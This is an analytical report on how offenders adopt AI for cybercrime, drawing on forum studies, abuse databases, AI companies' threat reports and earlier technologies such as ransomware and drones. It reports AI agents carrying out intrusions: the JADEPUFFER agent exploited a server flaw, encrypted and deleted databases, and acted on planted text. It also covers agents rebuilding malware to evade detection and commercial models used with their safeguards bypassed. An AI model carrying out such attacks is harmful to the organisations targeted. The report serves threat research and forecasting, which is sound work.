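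Talos supports its view by comparing people who had similar tools. The operators of a framework called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 numbered playbooks for them. The framework could go from research to lasting access without human action, and its operators broke into multiple organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. An apparently legitimate researcher wrote down which systems were in scope and what each kind of flaw would pay, and ended up with more than 40 catalogued findings. A novice seeking similar rewards told the model to "be creative" and find critical bugs in every category at once, then grew frustrated with the results.

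These comparisons are suggestive, but Talos inferred people's skill largely from the same files that recorded their results. If good results lead an analyst to rate someone as skilled, skill will seem to explain the results even when they came mostly from the AI. A better test would measure what people could do before they used AI, but investigators rarely have that information.

Anthropic is mostly describing labour and Talos is mostly describing judgement, so their positions are closer than they look. A capable person who once needed five colleagues may now need none. Someone who can't recognise a good result is still at a disadvantage, though the OALABS case suggests that this matters less at some steps than at others.

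### Where trial and error works

A possible explanation for the pattern is that AI makes up for missing skill where someone can check the result immediately, because an agent can see that an attempt failed and try again. If so, AI would help less with choosing victims, making money and staying hidden, where offenders find out late or never whether something worked.

The effect of quick checking can be large. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a step at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

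1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An operator who can recognise a successful result keeps trying until they get one, but someone who can't tell the ten results apart has to pick one, with the same 20% chance of success as a single attempt.

Repeated attempts help an attacker get in, because only one has to succeed, but they also make exposure more likely, because a single slip can reveal who the operator is. If each session carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a slip, the chance of at least one over 1,000 sessions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

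The OALABS case fits this pattern. Claude got immediate feedback on whether it had got into a system, and the attacker got into many. The only way to check the dollar figures in "Goldmine" was to try to sell something, and the attacker saw no error message when he uploaded his résumé.

The bulk mailer shows that whether a result can be checked depends partly on who is looking. Someone who knows email would see "2,050 sent, 2,050 delivered" as a warning, while someone who doesn't would think the mailing had succeeded. This may be the main way prior skill still helps, since an operator who recognises more failures gives the AI more chances to correct them. But noticing a failure is not enough. Google's figures showed the mailer's broken signatures day after day, and the AI still did not fix them.

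Quick feedback also doesn't help when the approach is hopeless. The tester's tool received the result of every guess, but a wrong guess showed only that one more password was wrong. If each attempt has practically no chance of success, a million attempts won't change much. A Chinese-speaking operator in the Talos study had the same problem. The operator's AI assistant performed more than 4,200 actions and found recordings from live surveillance cameras, but its attempt to take over a server caused only what looked like repeated crashes.

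Evidence from a larger group is mixed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used AI to develop tools such as malicious software, which a user can test straight away. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. But an intruder also finds out quickly whether they have reached the next machine, so if quick feedback makes AI useful, it should be useful there as well. Perhaps most of these people never got inside a network, or already had tools they trusted for lateral movement. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw somewhat more post-break-in activity and less tool development, so the low figure may not last.

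"Staying hidden" also covers two different tasks, evading detection and hiding one's identity. In the same data, 84.4% of accounts sought help with evading defences, more than for any other purpose. Attackers can check much of this work, since a security product either flags a piece of software or doesn't. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described had AI agents rebuild its malicious software until nothing detected it. Attackers can't test whether their identity is hidden in the same way, because an operator whom the police are quietly watching sees the same thing as one whom nobody has noticed. The explanation therefore applies much better to identity than to detection. Even for identity, the recovered logs are weak evidence, because investigators got them only from people who had already slipped up.

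How much AI helps offenders make money is the hardest part to judge. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on an extortionist who used Claude to analyse stolen data and refine extortion strategies, so AI can contribute at that stage. VPN Central reports that at least 17 organisations were targeted in that case. In the Talos study, a Spanish speaker who had switched to a model without safeguards got as far as preparing a withdrawal from a hacked cryptocurrency app. Refusals may therefore explain part of the OALABS attacker's trouble, and an open-weight model might not have refused. Investigators who read agent logs also see little of any negotiation or sale that takes place elsewhere. The miner's income is consistent with the idea about checking, since mining pays automatically and visibly, and the offender doesn't have to find a buyer or persuade a victim.

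Offenders may choose targets themselves because they want to. A hacktivist who hates a particular party has no reason to ask a model whom to attack. The React2Shell operator hardly chose, and tried a long list of sites that seemed to run the right software. Neither case shows how well an AI would choose targets if asked.

The explanation is a reasonable working assumption for separate technical steps, but little more than a guess for making money and choosing targets. A forecaster who uses it should watch for changes that speed up feedback on whether an attempt worked. For example, if a criminal marketplace priced stolen data within minutes, an agent could learn what sells by trial and error, and an operator who knew nothing about the trade could benefit.

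### What a composite score conceals

A company that watches thousands of accounts can't write a full profile of each, so it needs a way to decide which to examine first. Guru and colleagues built the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) for this. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The total puts an actor in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

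Many risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues instead add the parts, so a case with a zero in one part can still score above zero. Their example is an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces code that could spread by itself from machine to machine. Multiplication would give this case a score of zero because the user has no malicious intent, but the AI company would badly want to know about it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

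The total score also doesn't show where the points came from. Suppose two invented operators both score 50. One gets 30 points for their own profile, 5 for the model's contribution and 15 for impact. The other gets 5, 30 and 15. The first is an experienced criminal who barely needs AI, and the second is a beginner who depends on it. They may deserve equal attention today, but their forecasts should be very different, because a better model would probably help the beginner more, and a ban would probably set the beginner back more.

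A high total score can likewise hide a step at which the operator always fails. The OALABS attacker would presumably have scored well on the model's contribution and on potential impact, but his total would not have shown that he might not know how to get paid.

Guru and colleagues report a result that seems to support Anthropic's side of the argument about skill. Technical sophistication correlated with the rest of the score at only r = 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest (r² ≈ 0.08). Leaving skill out of the score barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

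This does not refute Talos, for three reasons. The rest of the score measures how worrying a case is, while Talos was writing about how much operators achieved. Skilled people may also ask the model to do less, which would lower their scores for its contribution even as their attacks improved. Finally, the data include only accounts that drew enough attention for Anthropic to ban them and describe them in detail. If some were noticed because the operator was skilled and others because an unskilled operator attempted something alarming, the link between skill and danger will look weaker in this group than among offenders generally.

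The total does work better than a count of techniques. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100. It had used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several low-risk actors had used more than 30. The group stood out for using a framework in which Claude Code carried out one stage of an attack after another and chose the next step itself.

Using AI for lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. Actors who did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives extra weight to the most harmful activities, including lateral movement.

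The most widely quoted ARiES result is that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people of low and middling skill using AI in live operations. A forecast depends heavily on which part of the score went up. If the models were contributing more, the next generation will probably push the figure higher. If Anthropic had become better at finding dangerous accounts, the rise is of little use for predicting what offenders will be able to do next year.

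## How fast offenders took up earlier technologies

A skill profile shows what an operator can do today. To estimate when many others will be able to do the same, a forecaster needs a rate of adoption, and can look for one in the history of earlier technologies. Offenders took up some of these very slowly. A Japanese cult tried to arm a small remote-controlled helicopter in 1994, but more than twenty years passed before any militant group was bombing its enemies from cheap drones every week.

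### Three models of adoption

The American sociologist Everett Rogers developed his theory of the diffusion of innovations in the early 1960s to explain how new ideas and practices spread. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies it to cybercrime. In Rogers's account, people hear of an innovation, form an opinion of it, and decide whether to adopt it. If they do, they put it to use, then keep it or give it up. People adopt an innovation sooner if it has a clear advantage, suits their needs and values, is simple, can be tried first, and produces results others can see.

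Offenders often lack that last incentive, because anyone who succeeds has reason to keep quiet. Word of mouth from people they trust therefore probably matters more. Dupont and colleagues cite a study of illegal music downloading by students, in which personal contacts had influenced 80% of those who took it up.

Rogers divided adopters by how early they start. The first 2.5% are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters, followed by an early majority of 34%, a late majority of 34%, and the last 16%. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. Growth is slow while few people have adopted and can show others, speeds up as adopters persuade their peers, and slows again when few remain to persuade. The percentages are only a convention, and they are hard to use before adoption has finished. Someone who has counted fifty users can't tell whether they are the innovators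 or the early majority without knowing how many people will eventually adopt.

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Their model has six parts:

1. preconditions that make the crime possible
2. barriers to entry, such as skill
3. ways to scale up
4. bottlenecks that hold growth back
5. defenders who are absent or ineffective
6. saturation, when competition or a shortage of resources limits further growth

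Criminal firms also can't attract venture capital or sell shares, so they have to fund new products from profits. A post about the paper, on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compares this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) proposes a four-stage model of how militant groups adopt consumer technologies. A group first tries a technology and mostly fails. During a period of iteration, the manufacturer improves the product for its ordinary customers, and the group benefits too. The group's success rate then jumps, and finally companies and governments respond with countermeasures. The model allows for groups that succeed at once and groups that never succeed, so it is hard to disprove and not much use for predicting when each stage will occur. It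 is still a good reason not to dismiss a clumsy first attempt.

Most violent groups wait for others to experiment with a technology first. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's view that they adopt a technology once it is cheap, available, proven and easy to use. But Broekaert and Clarke say the wider debate about what drives terrorist innovation is unsettled.

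### Ransomware as a business

In December 1989 an American biologist, Joseph Popp, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks that appeared to contain information about AIDS. The program on them eventually made a computer's files unusable and demanded $189, payable to a post-office box in Panama. Popp had to pay for disks and stamps, and his victims had to send money abroad by mail.

In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described a sound way to encrypt a victim's files. Criminals made little use of it for almost a decade, so a lack of know-how does not explain the long delay. When extortionists revived the idea around 2005, some made coding mistakes that let victims recover their files. They also collected ransoms through online payment services such as e-gold and Liberty Reserve, whose operators American authorities later prosecuted.

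The ransomware CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, accepted ransoms in Bitcoin, which no payment company could freeze or reverse. It spread through an existing network of hijacked computers, so its operators didn't have to build one. By 2016, developers were renting ransomware to affiliates for a share of the ransoms, and a Los Angeles hospital had paid about $17,000 to get its systems back.

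Five years later, some groups in the trade resembled companies. Lusthaus (2025) describes DarkSide and REvil as highly professional, organised networks. They were behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel across the eastern United States, and the software company Kaseya.

The six-part model fits this history well, with payment as the main bottleneck. But Anderson and colleagues published it in June 2021, between those two attacks, when ransomware was already a large industry. They hope it will help predict new crimes, but fitting it to a crime they already knew about can't test that.

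### Rented denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Vandals launched such attacks in the 1990s, but someone who wanted a rival offline had to find a person with a network of hijacked computers and trust them to do the job. In 2004 American prosecutors charged the head of a satellite-television retailer with hiring people to attack competitors' websites in 2003.

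Around 2010, sellers began offering the same thing through ordinary-looking websites, known as booters. Customers paid a small subscription and needed no technical skill or criminal contacts. This made the attacks easy to try, which speeds up adoption in Rogers's theory. Customers could also see whether the target had gone offline. One booter, Webstresser, had more than 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018. Many of them may never have launched an attack, so the number is better evidence of how easy it was to sign up than of how many people were offending.

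Booters soon met resistance. Payment companies rejected their customers, search engines showed warnings to people looking for them, and police in the United States and Europe went after operators and hundreds of customers in 2018 and 2019. The trade survived, but booters also limit one another's growth by competing for customers and for the machines that generate the traffic. Hughes and colleagues expect more automation to intensify this competition, so better software alone might not produce a matching rise in attacks.

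### Small drones

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried the year before to turn a remote-controlled helicopter into a chemical weapon, but all its experiments failed. According to Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, the cult had an estimated $1.5 billion or more at its peak, and its members included physicists and chemists from Japan's best universities.

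Others had similar trouble. In 2002 supporters of the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba bought control equipment with a supposed range of five miles, then complained to the seller that it lost its signal after 200 metres. An American who planned to attack the Pentagon in 2011 expected his model aircraft to carry 20 kilograms, but the ones he obtained could carry about 2.5. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list short range, difficult controls, small payloads and high prices as obstacles in this period. Hizballah overcame some of them with drones and training from Iran. It flew the drones over Israel in 2004, though only to observe.

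In January 2013, the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a drone that cost less than $2,000 and was tuned at the factory so that buyers could fly it straight away. Two years earlier, Libyan rebels had received surveillance drones worth $100,000 to $150,000 each. Worldwide sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015.

The Islamic State's drone purchases closely followed the market. One of its supply networks mostly bought parts for home-built drones in 2014 and switched to complete drones in 2015. Its operators kept a record of every mission so the group could learn from them. In October 2016, an explosive hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish fighters. Rassler (2018) reports in *The Islamic State and Drones* that the group carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month at the campaign's peak in spring 2017. He thinks the campaign probably followed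 at least a year of planning, though it looked sudden to outsiders.

The attacks then declined as the group lost territory. By September 2017, only seven sightings of its drones were reported in a month. Other groups copied its methods, though, and Dass (2026) lists several in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*. He considers the transfer of knowledge the most important outside influence on whether a group adopts drones.

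Learning takes time even with cheap hardware and outside teachers. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali, said Ukrainians had given its fighters a 30-day course in 2023 (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*). Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. The separatists first used attack drones in July 2024, about ten months after the training.

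In its first drone attack, in September 2023, al-Qaeda's Sahel affiliate JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues would have warned against dismissing JNIM because of that early failure.

### Two ways to measure the wait

The three histories look very different depending on when the clock starts.

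| Technology | First known use | Missing piece | Routine use | Years from first use | Years from missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1989 | Payment in Bitcoin, 2013 | About 2016 | 27 | 3 |
| Rented denial-of-service attacks | 2003 | Subscription websites, about 2010 | About 2013 | 10 | 3 |
| Armed small drones | 1994 | Cheap ready-to-fly models, 2013 | 2017 | 23 | 4 |

The last column is weak evidence that offenders need three or four years once the missing piece arrives, however long they had to wait for it. The dates of routine use are judgements, and moving one by two years would break the pattern. The missing pieces are also much easier to identify in hindsight. In 2006, a well-informed analyst could have concluded that e-gold had solved the ransom problem and forecast a boom years too early.

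All three technologies also succeeded. A fair average would be longer, because it would include those that offenders tried and abandoned or never took up. The drone figure describes only the leading group. JNIM, by contrast, formed in 2017, when cheap quadcopters were already on sale, and took about six years to attack with one. Three or four years is therefore a better estimate for the most capable offenders than for offenders in general.

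### Calculating with the curve

The simplest mathematical version of Rogers's S-shape is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, t₀ is the time when half of them have adopted, and k sets the speed of adoption. The curve is easier to work with as odds, the number who have adopted divided by the number who have not yet adopted. On a logistic curve the odds equal exp(k(t − t₀)), so they grow by the same factor every month.

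Suppose adoption rises from 10% to 50% in 12 months. The odds increase ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Then exp(12k) = 9, so k = ln 9 ÷ 12, or about 0.18 a month. Another 12 months multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9:1, or 90% adoption. Getting from 90% to 99% would take 13 more months.

Forecasting adoption from early counts works only if the forecaster knows how many people will eventually adopt, and nobody knows that for offenders. Suppose investigators find 10 offenders using a tool and, a year later, 50. Their forecast for a year after that depends on the eventual total, which they can't observe.

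| Offenders who will ever use the tool | k per month | Users at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.27 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 215 |

The two observations fit all three rows equally well. More early data does not help much, because the start of a logistic curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, whatever the curve's ceiling.

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, and describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. Yet only 58 of those groups first attacked with drones in 2025. The other 411 had started earlier, at an average of about 103 a year if they all started in the preceding four years. The number of newcomers may therefore be falling because fewer groups remain to adopt drones, or it may only appear to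 be falling because ACLED learns of some first attacks late.

The number of drone attacks can keep rising even if fewer new groups are taking up drones. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, about a fourfold rise, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333, more than a fivefold rise, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Both series count attacks, so neither is suitable for fitting a curve of how many groups have drones.

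The logistic curve also never falls. Fitted to the Islamic State's attacks in spring 2017, it could have predicted a plateau at best, but the number of attacks soon collapsed. It also can't represent a long stall, such as the years before ransomware offenders had a good way to collect money. When a known bottleneck limits adoption, estimating when someone will remove it is more useful than extending the curve.

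### Whether AI will spread faster

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues' iteration stage gives a good reason to expect AI to spread quickly among offenders. The Islamic State didn't have to make drones stable or cheap, because DJI was doing that for hobbyists. AI companies likewise spend heavily to make their agents more reliable for paying customers, and a criminal with an account gets the same improvements on the same day, without having to smuggle any equipment. Hughes and colleagues add that legitimate firms are putting much of their effort into automating administration and logistics, which many criminal businesses also need to grow.

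The same researchers argue that criminal markets do little to reward innovation. New ideas have no protection from competitors, information spreads poorly, there is no outside investment, and legitimate technology firms hire away talent. Many experiments fail, and those that succeed take a long time to mature. Legitimate start-ups also often find it expensive to adapt AI tools to their own work. Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that people have incentives to describe ordinary cybercrime as sophisticated, so reports of a technical leap deserve some suspicion.

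These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because using a finished product takes much less innovation than inventing one. Offenders were slow to solve the problems of ransom payments and drone flight themselves, but once others had solved them, the most capable offenders adopted the solutions within a few years. Weak innovation can explain both the long wait and the quick uptake, so it is a poor reason to expect slow adoption of AI tools that already work and that anyone can buy.

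The history of earlier technologies gives more reason to expect slow progress where no legitimate company sells what offenders need. Legitimate businesses will pay for software that writes code, sorts documents or answers customers, so those abilities should keep improving whether or not criminals innovate. There is very little legitimate demand for help with recruiting money mules or finding a trustworthy buyer for stolen data.

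AI companies also have more control over their products than drone makers do, because they can close a user's account, while DJI can't take back a drone it has sold. AI companies don't have this control over open-weight models.

If the most capable offenders follow the three-to-four-year pattern, the forecast depends on what counts as the missing piece. For offenders who ask for help with messages and code, it makes more sense to count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put routine use between late 2025 and late 2026. Fo those who hand over whole tasks, the better starting point is 2025, when several companies were selling coding agents, and routine use would then arrive in 2028 or 2029. It may come even sooner for this second group, because an agent needs no supply network and its makers improve it every few months.

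## Measuring offenders' use of AI from 2022 to 2026

If offenders are taking up AI as fast as they took up earlier technologies, using it for help with messages and code should have become routine between late 2025 and late 2026. Nobody can check this directly because offenders don't answer surveys. Instead, researchers have read criminal forums and counted reports of abuse, while AI companies and security firms have described the people they caught.

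These sources seem to disagree. The forum researchers found disappointment and a lot of small-time fraud, while the companies found a lone extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month and, later, an AI agent that carried out most of a ransomware attack.

### What people say on open forums

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for the names of AI products and for words such as "prompt" and "model". The search returned 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Far fewer were about using AI for crime, because a single matching word was enough to include a whole thread.

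They read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from groups that software had sorted by topic. For the remaining 2,603, they used a language model to pick out discussions of vibe coding, but about a fifth of its picks were unrelated to the subject. Its selection also made vibe coding look much more common than it did in the other two samples. The model labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone past an obstacle, but the researchers didn't use these labels because they were almost always wrong. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions to get a better sense of the forums.

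Novices got little out of AI. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. In 2024, people who said they had built one of these products admitted that it did nothing an unrestricted ChatGPT couldn't do. People who could already program saved time because they could spot the AI's mistakes, though mostly on ordinary software and often in their day jobs. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw or to make malicious software harder to detect.

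Spammers and small-time fraudsters used AI most. They filled blogs with generated text to earn advertising money, ran large numbers of fake social media accounts, and answered romance-scam victims in cloned voices. Much of this still took hours of editing and account management, and some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI also took business away from some offenders. Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from spam sites, and some romance scammers complained that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

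Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and found that forum users began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026. That date fits the range suggested by the earlier technologies, though a single match is only weak evidence for that range.

Most of the new coding was ordinary work for illegal businesses, such as building websites, rather than hacking. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from the tools. Others said they had finished a piece of software, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The few who discussed agents mostly used them for administration and running bots.

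The size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, and the language model had picked 548 of them. This method had exaggerated vibe coding before. The increase is probably real, because mentions of Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026 in a separate keyword count, but these data don't show what share of offenders it involved.

### Doubts among experienced offenders

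Dupont and colleagues collected data from some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The data came from Flare, a security company that employs one of the three authors. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163 conversations. In these, 1,661 people posted 2,264 messages on 21 forums. The researchers rated almost a third of the conversations as technically expert.

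Even these members mostly experimented with AI. Worries and objections made up 17.6% of the themes the researchers recorded, and half of those were doubts about whether AI worked well enough to be worth using. Members said that it wrote poor code and lost track of complicated tasks. Some warned that AI companies monitored what users typed and cooperated with the police. Others suspected that criminal AI services were traps, or that their makers would take whatever customers stole.

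They had reason to be suspicious of the market. Members named 27 AI products made for crime but mentioned only six more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots under another name. A buyer who has been cheated once may not try the next product, even if it works. Dupont and colleagues think this distrust helped slow adoption, along with the technology's complexity and offenders' precautions against being caught.

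Some of the doubt may also have been self-serving. One malware programmer, after explaining why AI couldn't replace people like him, wondered whether he was just protecting his job. Hughes and colleagues found that status on the forums depends partly on technical skill, which gives established members a motive to belittle a tool that might make their skill less special.

Both studies' percentages describe conversations that the researchers chose to include, not how many offenders use AI. Dupont and colleagues, for example, left out sexual images made with AI, while Hughes and colleagues found people selling them for about a dollar each. Some of the posts come from police and security analysts, who join these forums under false identities and have to post regularly to keep their cover.

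### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to look for a change in the harm people report, rather than studying what offenders say. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) does this with two public databases. It uses about 464 million entries from January 2022 to October 2023 in AbuseIPDB, which collects internet addresses that seem to be behind attacks or spam. It also uses 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023 in Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

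Their method, interrupted time-series analysis, fits a trend to the period before an event and checks whether the figures depart from it afterwards. In simplified form:

weekly reports = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since release

The term "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures any jump at the release, and d measures any change in the trend afterwards.

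On AbuseIPDB, the jump, c, was about 1.12 million addresses a week, or roughly 24% of the level the earlier trend had reached. On Chainabuse, it was 722 reports a week, or about 76%. Both jumps remained when Luu and Samuel allowed for each week's figure tending to resemble the previous week's and, for the Chainabuse scam reports, for the price of Bitcoin. In those stricter models, neither series showed a statistically significant change in trend.

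This shows that the counts rose at around that time, but not that ChatGPT caused the rise. Another change in late 2022 could have caused it. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and its collapse could have changed both how many scams took place and how many people were looking out for them.

The databases also depend on who reports. AbuseIPDB lets organisations connect their security systems to it, so its count can rise because more of them have connected, even if attacks have not increased. Neither database records whether the offender used AI.

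Luu and Samuel acknowledge that a comparison series would strengthen the method, but they didn't include one, and they warn readers to be cautious about inferring cause. Such a series could track a kind of abuse that ChatGPT could hardly assist. If that abuse had jumped in the same weeks, AI would be a poor explanation for the other increases.

Luu and Samuel found more of an immediate jump (c) than a gradual rise (d), which is another reason for doubt, because adoption usually builds up slowly. ChatGPT spread unusually quickly, so a fast effect isn't impossible, but a change in reporting or some other event explains a sudden jump at least as well.

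### What the AI companies saw

AI companies have better evidence about individuals, because they can read what a banned user asked for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is the original account of the extortionist's case. This person used Claude Code to break into networks as well as to analyse the stolen data, and demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid.

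Two other cases in the report are harder to reconcile with the forum studies. In one, a seller in Britain offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package, and apparently couldn't have written its more difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many buyers or victims there were, so he may have been better at making the ransomware than at selling it.

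In the other case, North Koreans took remote jobs at technology companies under false identities to earn money for the state. Such workers used to need years of training. The ones Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email by themselves, yet about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with being employed.

AI helped them a lot and novices on the forums very little, probably because the first group's work was legitimate. An employer sets a clear task, colleagues point out mistakes, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse an ordinary programming request. A beginner who wants to make money from hacking has none of these advantages.

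Google Threat Intelligence Group gave a more restrained account in February 2026, based mainly on the last quarter of 2025. State groups were using Gemini, Google's model, to research targets, write messages and fix code, and Google could sometimes connect this to real attacks. One group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and soon sent deceptive messages to all of them. But Google had not seen any state group gain what it called "breakthrough capabilities". It had also seen criminals advertising tools for building autonomous agents, but had found no evidence of their use.

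Google's investigators found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to run its own AI model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Sceptics on the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied had said much the same about rival products.

### The first ransomware attack run by an agent

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of ransomware driven from start to finish by an AI agent. The original account is *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), by Sysdig's head of threat research, Michael Clark. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* places the attack in late June.

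The agent got into an internet-facing server through a publicly known flaw in Langflow, a free program for building AI applications. It searched that machine for passwords and access keys, then moved to its main target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand, and then deleted whole databases.

Clark has fairly strong evidence that a language model was choosing the steps of the attack. The attack code was full of comments explaining why each action was worthwhile, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, a new program that dealt with the specific cause arrived 31 seconds later. The agent also acted on text that someone had planted for it to find, which suggests that at least part of what it attacked was a decoy. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code.

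The extortion was badly done. According to Clark, the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note also gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The address belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and Clark can't tell whether the attacker owned it or the model reproduced it from its training data. In the latter case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents do best where they can check the result at once. The agent found out within seconds that a login had failed, but it got no feedback showing that the ransom demand made no sense.

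People did more than the phrase "end to end" implies. Clark told CyberScoop that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so somebody had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it can't say how much of the plan came from the operator, or whether somebody was watching and could have stepped in.

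These qualifications disappeared as the story spread. By August, Cybercrime Magazine's *AI Agent Carried Out A Ransomware Attack Without Any Human Oversight* (2026) was quoting a podcast guest who said the attack had involved "zero human intervention from start to finish", though she also said in the same passage that the agent "was given a target".

WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* acknowledges that most of what is known about the attack comes from Sysdig, so repeated coverage didn't add much evidence either. Sysdig also sells software for detecting such attacks, and Clark's advice to readers includes using that kind of software. To his credit, he published the lost key and the doubtful Bitcoin address, which make his attacker look less impressive. Expel, another security company, told readers in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*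 (2026) that the attack sounded scarier than it was.

The claim that JADEPUFFER was a "first" was also narrow, because its new element was the extortion. Alger (2026) had reported in May on an earlier Sysdig case, in which an agent took over after a break-in, found a database and copied its contents.

Academics can exaggerate as well. Dupont and colleagues criticise a 2025 report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. A forecaster who started from that figure would have concluded that adoption was nearly complete when forum users had barely begun to adopt AI.

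### How both pictures can be true

The forum researchers and the companies were mostly looking at different people, and each kind of evidence has its own blind spots.

| Evidence | Can count | Cannot count | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Threads, products, prices and complaints over several years | Private groups and people who keep quiet | Too little skilled use |
| Abuse databases | Reported addresses and scams, week by week | Unreported crime, or whether the offender used AI | Could go either way |
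| AI companies' records | Banned accounts and what their owners asked for | Use of other companies' models, and much of what offenders did afterwards | Published cases more dramatic than typical ones |
| Security firms' investigations | Actions on the machines they could observe | The agent's instructions, and attacks on everyone else | Too much novelty and autonomy |

A small number of capable people can also do a great deal of harm without changing the average. Suppose 10,000 forum members try AI for hacking and all but 20 give up, while those 20 each break into 17 organisations. A forum researcher could accurately report that 99.8% of the members gave up, and an AI company could accurately publish 20 alarming case studies with 340 victims between them. The researcher's figure would be the better guide to what a typical novice can do, but the case studies would be more useful for deciding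 how much damage to prepare for.

Offenders' silence about their AI use is probably a bigger problem than the number of threads the researchers read. If nobody describes a success in 300 randomly chosen threads, the true share of threads that do could still be as high as about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. The 20,000 further discussions make even a 1% share unlikely. But the British ransomware seller shows that someone can use AI heavily and post in public without adding to the count. He advertised on Dread, one of the forums Dupont and colleagues covered, during the months they studied. His posts would have looked like any other ransomware advertisement, and he had good reason not to mention Claude. Another seller in the same study promoted his software by stressing that AI hadn't written it.

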